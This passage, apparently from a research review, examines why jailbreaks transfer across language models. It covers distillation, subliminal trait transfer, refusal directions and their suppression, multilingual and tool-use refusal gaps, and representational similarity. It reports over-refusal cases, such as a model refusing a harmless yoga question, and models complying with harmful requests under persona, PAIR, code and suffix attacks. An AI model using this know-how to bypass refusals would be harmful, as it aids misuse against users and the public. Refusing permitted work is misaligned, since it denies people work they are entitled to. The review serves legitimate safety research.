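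A control group could have settled much of this, but the paper reports none in which the same models were fine-tuned on a similar amount of unrelated text or in which each model had a different teacher. If unrelated text lowered SAR just as much, the common teacher would not be the cause. The models in the Claude stage had also already been distilled once, so some of the later fall in SAR may come from more fine-tuning rather than from Claude's outputs in particular.

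The six-model result may have little to do with safety training. The original models appear to be the six that the appendix describes as base models, "not safety-aligned". A pretrained model without safety training may fail to give a harmful answer because it rambles or does not follow the request, and teaching it to answer questions would make it easier to "compromise". The eight-model pool is more relevant because all eight had received instruction or reasoning training before the experiment.

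The results are limited evidence about ordinary jailbreaks because most of the tests used optimized suffixes and let the attacker search on every model in the pool. These tests measured whether a single input could work across models, not whether a prompt developed on one model would work on another that the attacker had never accessed. One test in the appendix used readable prompts, rewritten by another model, on eight models and on versions of them trained on Claude text. The paper reports the same trend there, but it plots cases selected separately for each group, with 25 requests for the original models and 22 for the distilled ones.

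The paper's smallest experiment is better evidence of shared weaknesses. The researchers trained 20 varied image classifiers on 240,000 handwritten digits labeled by one teacher. The number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell substantially, though how easy each classifier was to attack did not noticeably change. Weaker individual models therefore cannot explain the fall, and neither can a loss of refusals, because these classifiers had none. But all of them trained on the same new images as well as the same teacher's labels. Training a second set of students on those images with the correct labels would have shown which of the two mattered.

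*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) addressed weakened refusals by including the student's own refusals in the training data. In all three of its teacher–student pairs, distillation on harmless instructions increased both representation similarity and the rate at which jailbreak prompts created for a source model worked on a target model. Because of that precaution, these results strengthen the case for distillation as a cause beyond what the SAR results alone support.

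### Traits passed through unrelated data

Removing harmful or suspicious examples from a teacher's outputs may not prevent the student from picking up the teacher's traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a teacher model instructed to love owls. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers also came to prefer owls.

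Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting weights, and they failed to produce it between models with different starting weights. Their mathematical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training a student on the outputs of a teacher with the same starting weights moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

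Blank and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the activations and found that telling the teacher to love an animal had much the same effect as adding a single fixed vector to its activations. Training on the teacher's numbers taught the student a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, so training one model on another's numbers should pass on little of the preference. In their test, a vector from Qwen or OLMo reliably helped to predict number sequences from the same model, but vectors from OLMo made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

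*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model, though sharing one helps a great deal. The paper used small open research models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. It counted how many students came to favor the teacher's favorite animal more than every control student did, and measured by how much.

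| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect persisted after every change, but it was usually small between different models. It was stronger and more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. In those tests, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. However, the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left the names out of the training signal in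 one pair of different-sized models, the transfer almost disappeared. A company that trains on text copied from a competitor's chatbot does not normally have the full probabilities, so the weaker results for number sequences are probably the better guide to that case.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of fine-tuning produce the effect. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. The best-known method of this kind is LoRA, named in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all of a model's parameters, so it is evidently not limited to low-rank training.

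Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary answers than through numbers. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to favor the opinions of one of two groups, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three task datasets, including one of arithmetic word problems. They then trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on those answers. In every condition, the students of the two opposed teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. The arithmetic data contained no opinion questions, and the Qwen and OLMo students did not share a base model with the teachers.

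None of this shows that a weakness to a particular jailbreak passes from teacher to student. A preference for owls affects many answers similarly, while a jailbreak weakness appears only on certain prompts. Blank and colleagues found that when a single vector captured an instruction poorly, the student did not learn the trait. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that knowledge of a science benchmark passed to students even through number sequences, but concluded that different properties of a teacher survive different kinds of distillation. To test whether jailbreak weaknesses transfer, researchers would have to give a teacher a known weakness, train students from several families on its harmless outputs, and compare them with students of an otherwise identical teacher without the weakness.

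## Refusal directions inside models

Shared data or training goals can make two models fail on the same prompt only by making them compute something similar when they process it. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine that computation. In many open chat models, they have found a refusal direction, which is a direction in activation space along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which influences whether the model refuses. Two models can both have a refusal direction and still react differently to the same jailbreak, so finding one in each does not show that they have the same refusal mechanism or the same weakness.

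### Estimating the direction

The estimate is a subtraction. Researchers run a set of harmful requests through the model, record the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and average them. They do the same for harmless requests and take the difference:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model with two can show the arithmetic. In this model, three harmful requests produce the activations (4, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 2), with a mean of (5, 2), and three harmless ones produce (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0), with a mean of (2, 1). Then r = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). A prompt's score along this direction is three times its first number plus its second. The harmful requests score 15, 16 and 20, and the harmless ones 4, 8 and 9. A threshold of 12, halfway between the two average scores,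 separates the groups.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of requests, including those unrelated to refusal. If the harmful requests were also longer, r would partly reflect length. A direction that separates the requests may therefore not control refusal, so researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Detecting a concept and controlling it can require different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the output. The best direction for changing the output was usually closer to the plain difference in means.

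### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

The main evidence for refusal directions comes from a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used separate prompts to choose the best one.

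To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, they then suppressed it while each model responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now they often complied. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

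These tests are much stronger evidence than a correlation, though "necessary" is a little too strong for some of the models. In a further test with the direction disabled, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so something besides this direction apparently supported refusal in that model. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. The tests also do not show that the direction is unique, since the researchers picked the best of many candidates in each model.

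### Three ways for models to be similar

Researchers cannot compare two models' refusal directions coordinate by coordinate. Each model's coordinates depend on its random starting weights and its training, so the third coordinate of one model's activations has no particular relation to the third coordinate of another's. The models may also have different numbers of coordinates.

Two more invented models show why this matters. All three models below refuse a prompt if it scores above 12.

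| Model (invented) | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Direction r | Activation on one jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 11, complies |
| B | (−2, 5) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) | 11, complies |
| C | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | 16, refuses |

Model B is model A with its axes rotated by 90 degrees. The two models give every prompt the same score, but the cosine between their refusal directions is 0, which means the directions are at right angles. Models A and C have the same refusal direction, so their cosine is 1, but the jailbreak works on A and fails on C because C processes that prompt differently.

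"These models have similar refusal directions" can therefore mean three things:

- They have a similar kind of mechanism, in which some direction controls refusal. This is true of A, B and C.
- They respond similarly to the same inputs. For this jailbreak, it is true only of A and B.
- Researchers can map the direction from one model to the other. This is true of all three, since a quarter turn takes A's direction to B's and C's is already the same.

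Jailbreak transfer depends on what two models do with the same prompt, so only a similar response to the same inputs directly predicts it. A mapping between the two models' activations would also predict transfer if it matched the activations that the jailbreak produces in each model, but a mapping that works on ordinary text may not match those.

### Similar mechanisms, different information

There is good evidence that different models refuse through a similar kind of mechanism. Besides the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a common structure in OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Just before each model begins its answer, its activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than over the words of the request, and the refusal decision appears in those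 few dimensions.

However, the information that influences the decision to refuse seems to differ between models. In OLMo and GPT-OSS, it was mainly whether the request was harmful. In Llama, it was a broader range of moral content, and the results for Qwen were unclear. If these differences are real, a rewording that hides the harm and keeps other moral cues might get past OLMo but not Llama. The causal evidence is strong only for OLMo, where Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs.

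OLMo's developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also examine when the mechanism formed. The model's representation of moral content was in place by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it without rebuilding it. But the refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model.

Pretraining on similar web text could lead two models to represent harm in similar ways. But if OLMo is typical, the link from harm to refusal comes largely from each developer's own later training, which limits how much the overlapping text can explain.

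### How readable attacks change activations

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model's representation of harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, is separate from its refusal direction, at the end of the chat template that follows. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, so researchers need to track at least these two things to tell whether models respond similarly to an attack.

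In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions under three readable attacks, but not under optimized suffixes, which Arditi and colleagues had already found to suppress the refusal direction. The table describes the activations before the model starts to answer.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Harmfulness active, refusal suppressed | Both moderately to strongly active |
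| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Harmfulness suppressed, refusal active | Both moderately to strongly active, but less like a plain harmful request than under the persona attack |
| Recasting as code | Both suppressed | Both close to their level on harmless requests |

The code attack is the best example here of the two models responding similarly. Both processed harmful requests in code much as they processed harmless ones. Mismatched generalization would predict this if recognition of harm had not carried over to that format. The persona attack on Llama looks more like competing objectives, since the model registered the harm but did not refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues found much the same pattern in three models in their role-play experiments.

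The other two attacks fit a common mechanism less well. Under PAIR, Llama complied even though its refusal direction was active, so something besides the score along that direction must also affect the outcome. The persona attack left the two models in quite different states. Two models can apparently fail under the same attack for different internal reasons. If so, a similar response along these two directions would make transfer likely but would not be required for it.

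The Llama results cover only successful attacks, so they do not show how failed ones differ. PAIR normally adapts its prompts to the model under attack, so Llama and Qwen may not have received the same prompts.

Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to five model families. The harmfulness and refusal directions were distinct in all five while the model was writing its answer, but how clearly they separated before the answer varied by family. Chua and colleagues list Qwen among the models with the least clear separation, although elsewhere they report cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 for most of Qwen's layers.

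They also trained models to activate the two directions together. PAIR's success rate on Qwen fell from 74.8% to 14.0%, and average success over four attacks fell more than fourfold on both Qwen and Llama. These results make the separation a plausible cause of the weakness in both models. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Mapping directions between models

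Experiments with harmless concepts show that some directions can be mapped from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to match the activation spaces of their three models. Mapped directions for detecting truthfulness or sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own directions. Directions for changing the output usually kept less of their effect, though nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

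Other studies also had mixed success. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), directions from smaller Llama 3 models mostly had similar effects in a larger one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used mapped directions to change the language a model answered in, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. For refusal itself, Cristofano (2026) reports in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* that a mapped direction influenced refusal in all eight pairs of models tested, including pairs from different developers.

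A successful mapping is evidence that two models organize a concept in compatible ways, but a particular jailbreak may still not produce corresponding activations in both, as models A and C illustrate.

### One direction or several

Work since 2024 has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that refusal involves multidimensional cones, which are regions containing infinitely many directions that can each control refusal.

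Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed to both induce and suppress refusal. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and adding more helped little. But several distinct directions worked about equally well. When the researchers instead told the models to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal.

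Different directions can have the same effect. In invented model A, moving an activation along (1, 0) raises its refusal score even though that is not the refusal direction, r. Any direction at less than a right angle to r will do the same if the push is strong enough. Many directions can therefore induce refusal without the model having many separate refusal mechanisms.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

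Suppressing a direction revealed more of a difference between kinds of refusal. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core and that each also has its own features.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reached a similar conclusion with a more controlled design. They wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asked for something unknowable, one asked for something unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions of these. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79.

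The overlap was lopsided. A classifier trained to recognize unsafe requests was also 80% to 86% accurate on unknowable ones, while a classifier trained on unknowable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mistaken refusals may also have a different direction from correct ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a dangerous-sounding sentence. The average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and it varied from task to task. Suppressing the harmful-refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so a developer could not use it to fix over-refusal without weakening safety. The study covers one model, and its harmful and harmless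 prompts came from different datasets, so some of the difference may come from their wording.

These findings are relevant to transfer because two models could have closely matching main directions and still differ in the features that matter for a particular kind of request. A comparison of one direction per model would miss that difference.

### One model in many languages

The word "universal" in this research sometimes refers to languages instead of models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and tested models from several families in those languages and English. A refusal direction estimated from English requests also controlled refusal in the other languages. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked nearly as broadly in the three models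 used for that test.

This transfer is between languages within a single model. The same weights process every language, so the languages' refusal directions share a coordinate system and can be compared by cosine similarity, which was high. The result does not show that Llama's refusal direction matches Qwen's.

A common refusal direction does not guarantee that a model will refuse equally often in every language. With no intervention, the three models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of harmful requests in English but 57% to 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English partly to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means cleaner separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese.

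A model can also detect harm in every language and still refuse unevenly across them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. The harm signal in the model's middle layers was largely shared across the languages, though it was stronger in English. The change in activations that accompanied refusal came later and was nearly at right angles to the harm signal, with cosines of at most 0.10.

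Yoruba was the only language in the 2025 study that was clearly low-resource, meaning that little text and few language tools exist for training models in it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. In English, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests and had a separation score of 0.356. The last column of the table gives the compliance rate after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the model's activations.

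| Language | Separation score | Harmful requests answered | Answered with English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |

The English direction almost eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian but only about halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. The direction estimated from Belarusian worked almost as well as the English one on most languages, while the one estimated from Bashkir had hardly any effect on refusal in English.

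A likely reason is that the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests in that language contains little related to refusal.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, which seems right. Ivanova also concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages fail on every language tested, but the published figures do not quite support that. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from about 25% to 72%, or 63% of the largest possible increase. The Bashkir direction fails more clearly. These results all come from one model, so the degree of universality could differ in others.

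### Refusal and tool calls

If one direction fully controlled refusal, it should also control whether a model acts on a harmful request through tools. Gupta and colleagues tested this in the five models whose chat refusals often failed to carry over to tool calls. Making tools available weakened activation along the refusal direction in four of them and had no detectable effect in the fifth, Llama.

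Lower activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues then restored the activation to its level in the matching chat request and counted how many unsafe calls this prevented. The last column compares refusal directions estimated from chat with those estimated from prompts that include tools.

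| Model | AUC | Unsafe calls prevented | Cosine of chat and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 34% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 24% | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 20% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 13% | 0.21 |

Prediction and control clearly differ here. Llama had the highest AUC, but restoring the signal prevented the smallest share of its unsafe calls. This may be because its chat and tool directions differ so much, though Qwen and Mistral also showed little control despite well-aligned directions. Gemma's 90% is less impressive than it looks because in nearly all of those cases the model made no call at all. Of the calls the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

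The same experiments only partly reproduced the original finding about chat. Suppressing the direction made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse fewer harmful chat requests, but it raised Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. These mixed results may reflect how the directions were estimated more than differences between the models. Gupta and colleagues chose each layer by how far apart harmful and harmless requests were, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose directions by their effect on refusal. Only Command R's direction passed the earlier study's check that suppressing it leaves responses to harmless prompts largely unchanged. A better choice of direction might have given more control in Qwen and Llama, but in Mistral and Gemma, no layer the researchers considered passed the check.

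## Similar internal representations as a predictor of transfer

A refusal direction is only one feature of a model. Researchers can also compare how two models represent thousands of harmless prompts that have nothing to do with refusal, then check whether models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. If each company's safety training had its own unrelated flaws, there would be little reason for this similarity to predict whether jailbreaks transfer.

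### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present a well-known and much disputed general version of the idea that separately trained models represent inputs alike. They propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different tasks, or from images instead of text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, text and images are the shadows, and models recover the same world from both.

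"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' internal representations to converge. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions. The paper also proves that certain learners in an idealized world would learn the same similarities between inputs, whatever kind of observation they learned from. The proof assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about the world, but captions and photographs both lose some of it.

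Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were also more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which captioned images resemble each other. But the agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. They also note that AI researchers favor similar designs, which could make models alike for reasons unrelated to reality.

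### Criticisms and tests since 2024

Some of the apparent convergence may come from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise some measures' chance scores, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

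They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language models' ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all inputs at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how much the two models' nearest neighbors for each input overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances, and they call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

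Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove real trends when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. For the original Llama models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also reexamine a report by Koepke and colleagues that neighbor overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. Adding inputs while keeping the number of neighbors fixed makes the test stricter, because the nearest neighbors are closer together. The overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the number of inputs.

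*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbor overlap differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Its own evidence of shared global structure comes from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest total link length. But in the models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the links shared by two such trees joined an input to its nearest neighbor.

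Other critics question what causes the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found higher CKA between randomly initialized language models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but grants that researchers disagree about what the models are converging toward.

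Jailbreaks could transfer between models even if the Platonic hypothesis is false, because two models could learn the same distorted picture of the world from the same web text and so fail on the same prompts. Jailbreak researchers have used neighbor overlap, the kind of similarity that has held up best against the criticism.

### Measuring shared neighbors

Angell, Brinkmann and He gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, four fifths of the way through the layers, and found the 100 prompts with the closest activations to each prompt. Each of these is a link from one prompt to another. The similarity of two models is then

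similarity = links found in both models ÷ distinct links found in either model

An invented case with four prompts and one neighbor each shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | a | c |
| c | d | d |
| d | c | c |

The models share three links (a to b, c to d and d to c). Two others, b to a and b to c, each occur in only one model. The models therefore share three of the five distinct links, a similarity of 0.6.

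Huh and colleagues instead divide the number of shared neighbors by the number of neighbors per prompt, which would give 3/4 = 0.75 here, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. If two models share a fraction p of each prompt's neighbors on average, the formula above gives p / (2 − p). Gröger and colleagues prove that, with k neighbors per prompt and n prompts, p averages k / (n − 1) for unrelated models. With 100 neighbors and 10,000 prompts, p is about 1%, which gives a similarity of 0.005.

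The measure depends only on which points are neighbors, so rotating a model's activations does not change it. The invented models A and B from the discussion of refusal directions would have a similarity of 1, since their axes differ by a quarter turn. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts to keep refusal out of the comparison. But they chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

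### The test on 20 models

The 20 open models came from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies from the StrongREJECT benchmark to each of 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of more than two million responses. Repeating the prompts was useful because for nearly one in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

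All of the prompts existed before the test, so nobody had developed them on the source model, which here means only the model whose results the researchers used to predict results on the target. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models (20 × 19), they measured how well a prompt's strength on the source (its average score there) predicted success on the target, which they defined as a highest score of at least 0.5.

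They measured this with the AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC used earlier for tool calls. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. For example, if two prompts with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 succeed on the target, and two with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 fail, there are four ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher source strength in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75.

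A high AUROC means that the source ranks the prompts in roughly the right order for the target, which is possible even if only 2% of them succeed there. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of its ten scores is good, so the successes include prompts that usually fail.

No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. Similar representations therefore looked sufficient for transfer in this sample, but not necessary. The relationship was tighter and more linear among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

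This pattern is based on only 190 distinct comparisons, not 380, because similarity is the same in both directions and the researchers averaged the AUROC over both directions of each pair. Of these comparisons, 57 are between models from the same family. Only six models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the tighter relationship among them is based on 15 comparisons, four of them within a family.

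Model family is an obvious confounder of the correlation between representational similarity and transfer. In a February talk, Angell (2026) said that models from the same family tended to be more similar, and that they may share training data or learn from one another through distillation. They may also share refusal data, which could make them fail on the same prompts even if their representations differ. Angell called the correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else.

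Ability is another possible confounder, because models of similar ability may both represent prompts similarly and be able to read the same ciphers. Some prompts are strong against almost every model, which raises the AUROC of every pair but cannot explain why AUROC is higher for more similar models. A stricter analysis would compare only models from different families and control for ability.

### Where similarity and transfer come apart

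During the same talk, an audience member proposed a counterexample. A model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. The study could not have found this exception because all 20 models had received safety training.

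Chang and colleagues trained copies of one pretrained model on different safety data, and the copies were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. This comes close to the proposed case, but nobody appears to have measured the neighbor overlap between the copies. If it was high, as one would expect, then similar representations are not sufficient for transfer.

Strong transfer between models with dissimilar representations is easier to explain. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its activations. Suppose one model computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its vector of activations on text x and w is a vector of weights. A second model has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The Q's cancel, so the two models give the same output for every text, and any input attack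 that works on one also works on the other.

By contrast, an attack that adds a vector δ directly to the activations has the same effect on both models only if w · Qδ = w · δ. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the strongest such attack on the first model has on average only about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and it is equally likely to push the output in either direction. In experiments with language models, learned vectors fed in before the prompt mostly failed on other models, though they could transfer between models with closely aligned activations.

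A rotation would not lower the similarity score, because each prompt would keep the same neighbors. But Q can also stretch some coordinates more than others, which does change the neighbors, so two models could respond identically to every jailbreak and still have a low similarity score. Jailbreaks are text, so whether they transfer depends on whether the two models respond alike, and similar activations are only one way for that to happen.

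### The distillation experiment

To go beyond a correlation, Angell and colleagues changed how similar two models were and measured the effect on transfer. They trained one model, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 Alpaca instructions, all of them harmless. To preserve the student's safety training, they added 5,120 of its own earlier refusals. According to Angell, the student's refusals break down without these examples.

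They did this with three pairs from different families: Llama 3.1 8B teaching Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B teaching Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B teaching Qwen2.5 14B. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the Gemma pair, so the share of common neighbors grew from about 44% to 59%. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because each student is compared with itself before and after the additional training. Its architecture, size, pretraining and teacher stayed the same, so none of these can explain the change. Something about the additional training must have caused it, though not necessarily the similarity of the representations.

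The measure of transfer matters here. The researchers took the prompts whose average score on the student was above a threshold, and averaged the highest scores that those prompts got on the teacher. In the test with the fixed StrongREJECT prompts, neither the prompts nor the teacher changed, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. The average could rise only because a different set of prompts now defeated the student, as in this invented case:

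| Prompt (invented) | Score on teacher | Defeats student before | Defeats student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Average transfer | | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Angell described a well-known persona jailbreak that had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but did little against Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen mostly resisted the jailbreak too. Qwen had apparently picked up some of Llama's resistance, which fits the idea that the two models had come to process the prompt similarly.

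But transfer could also rise because the student became more robust in general. Only the strongest prompts would still work on it, and those would work better on almost any target, just as attacks on the most robust web agents usually worked on weaker ones. Testing these prompts on a third, unrelated model would help separate the two explanations, because if representations are the cause, transfer should rise mainly toward the teacher. Fine-tuning also commonly weakens refusals, but this is a less likely explanation, because weaker prompts would then succeed against the student and probably lower the average transfer rate.

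In a second test, the researchers optimized new adversarial suffixes against each student, before and after distillation, and tried them on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% in relative terms for another, and larger still for the biggest. These prompts were different, which answers part of the objection. But the comparison still included only suffixes that were strong against the student, so general robustness could again account for some of the gain.

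It is also unclear whether similar representations or similar responses cause transfer. Distillation trains a student to answer as its teacher does, which also changes the student's activations. Similar responses might therefore cause the transfer, with similar activations as a by-product. The timing is only weak evidence for the representation account, because similarity rose sharply and then leveled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two differed because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

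The rise in similarity may also be partly specific to the training data. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity came from the same Alpaca set as the training instructions, so the students had apparently been trained on the prompts used to test them. Testing on a separate set of prompts would show whether similarity also rises outside the training data, and training a student on answers from an unrelated teacher would show how much of the rise comes from fine-tuning alone.

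### More than a failure to generalize?

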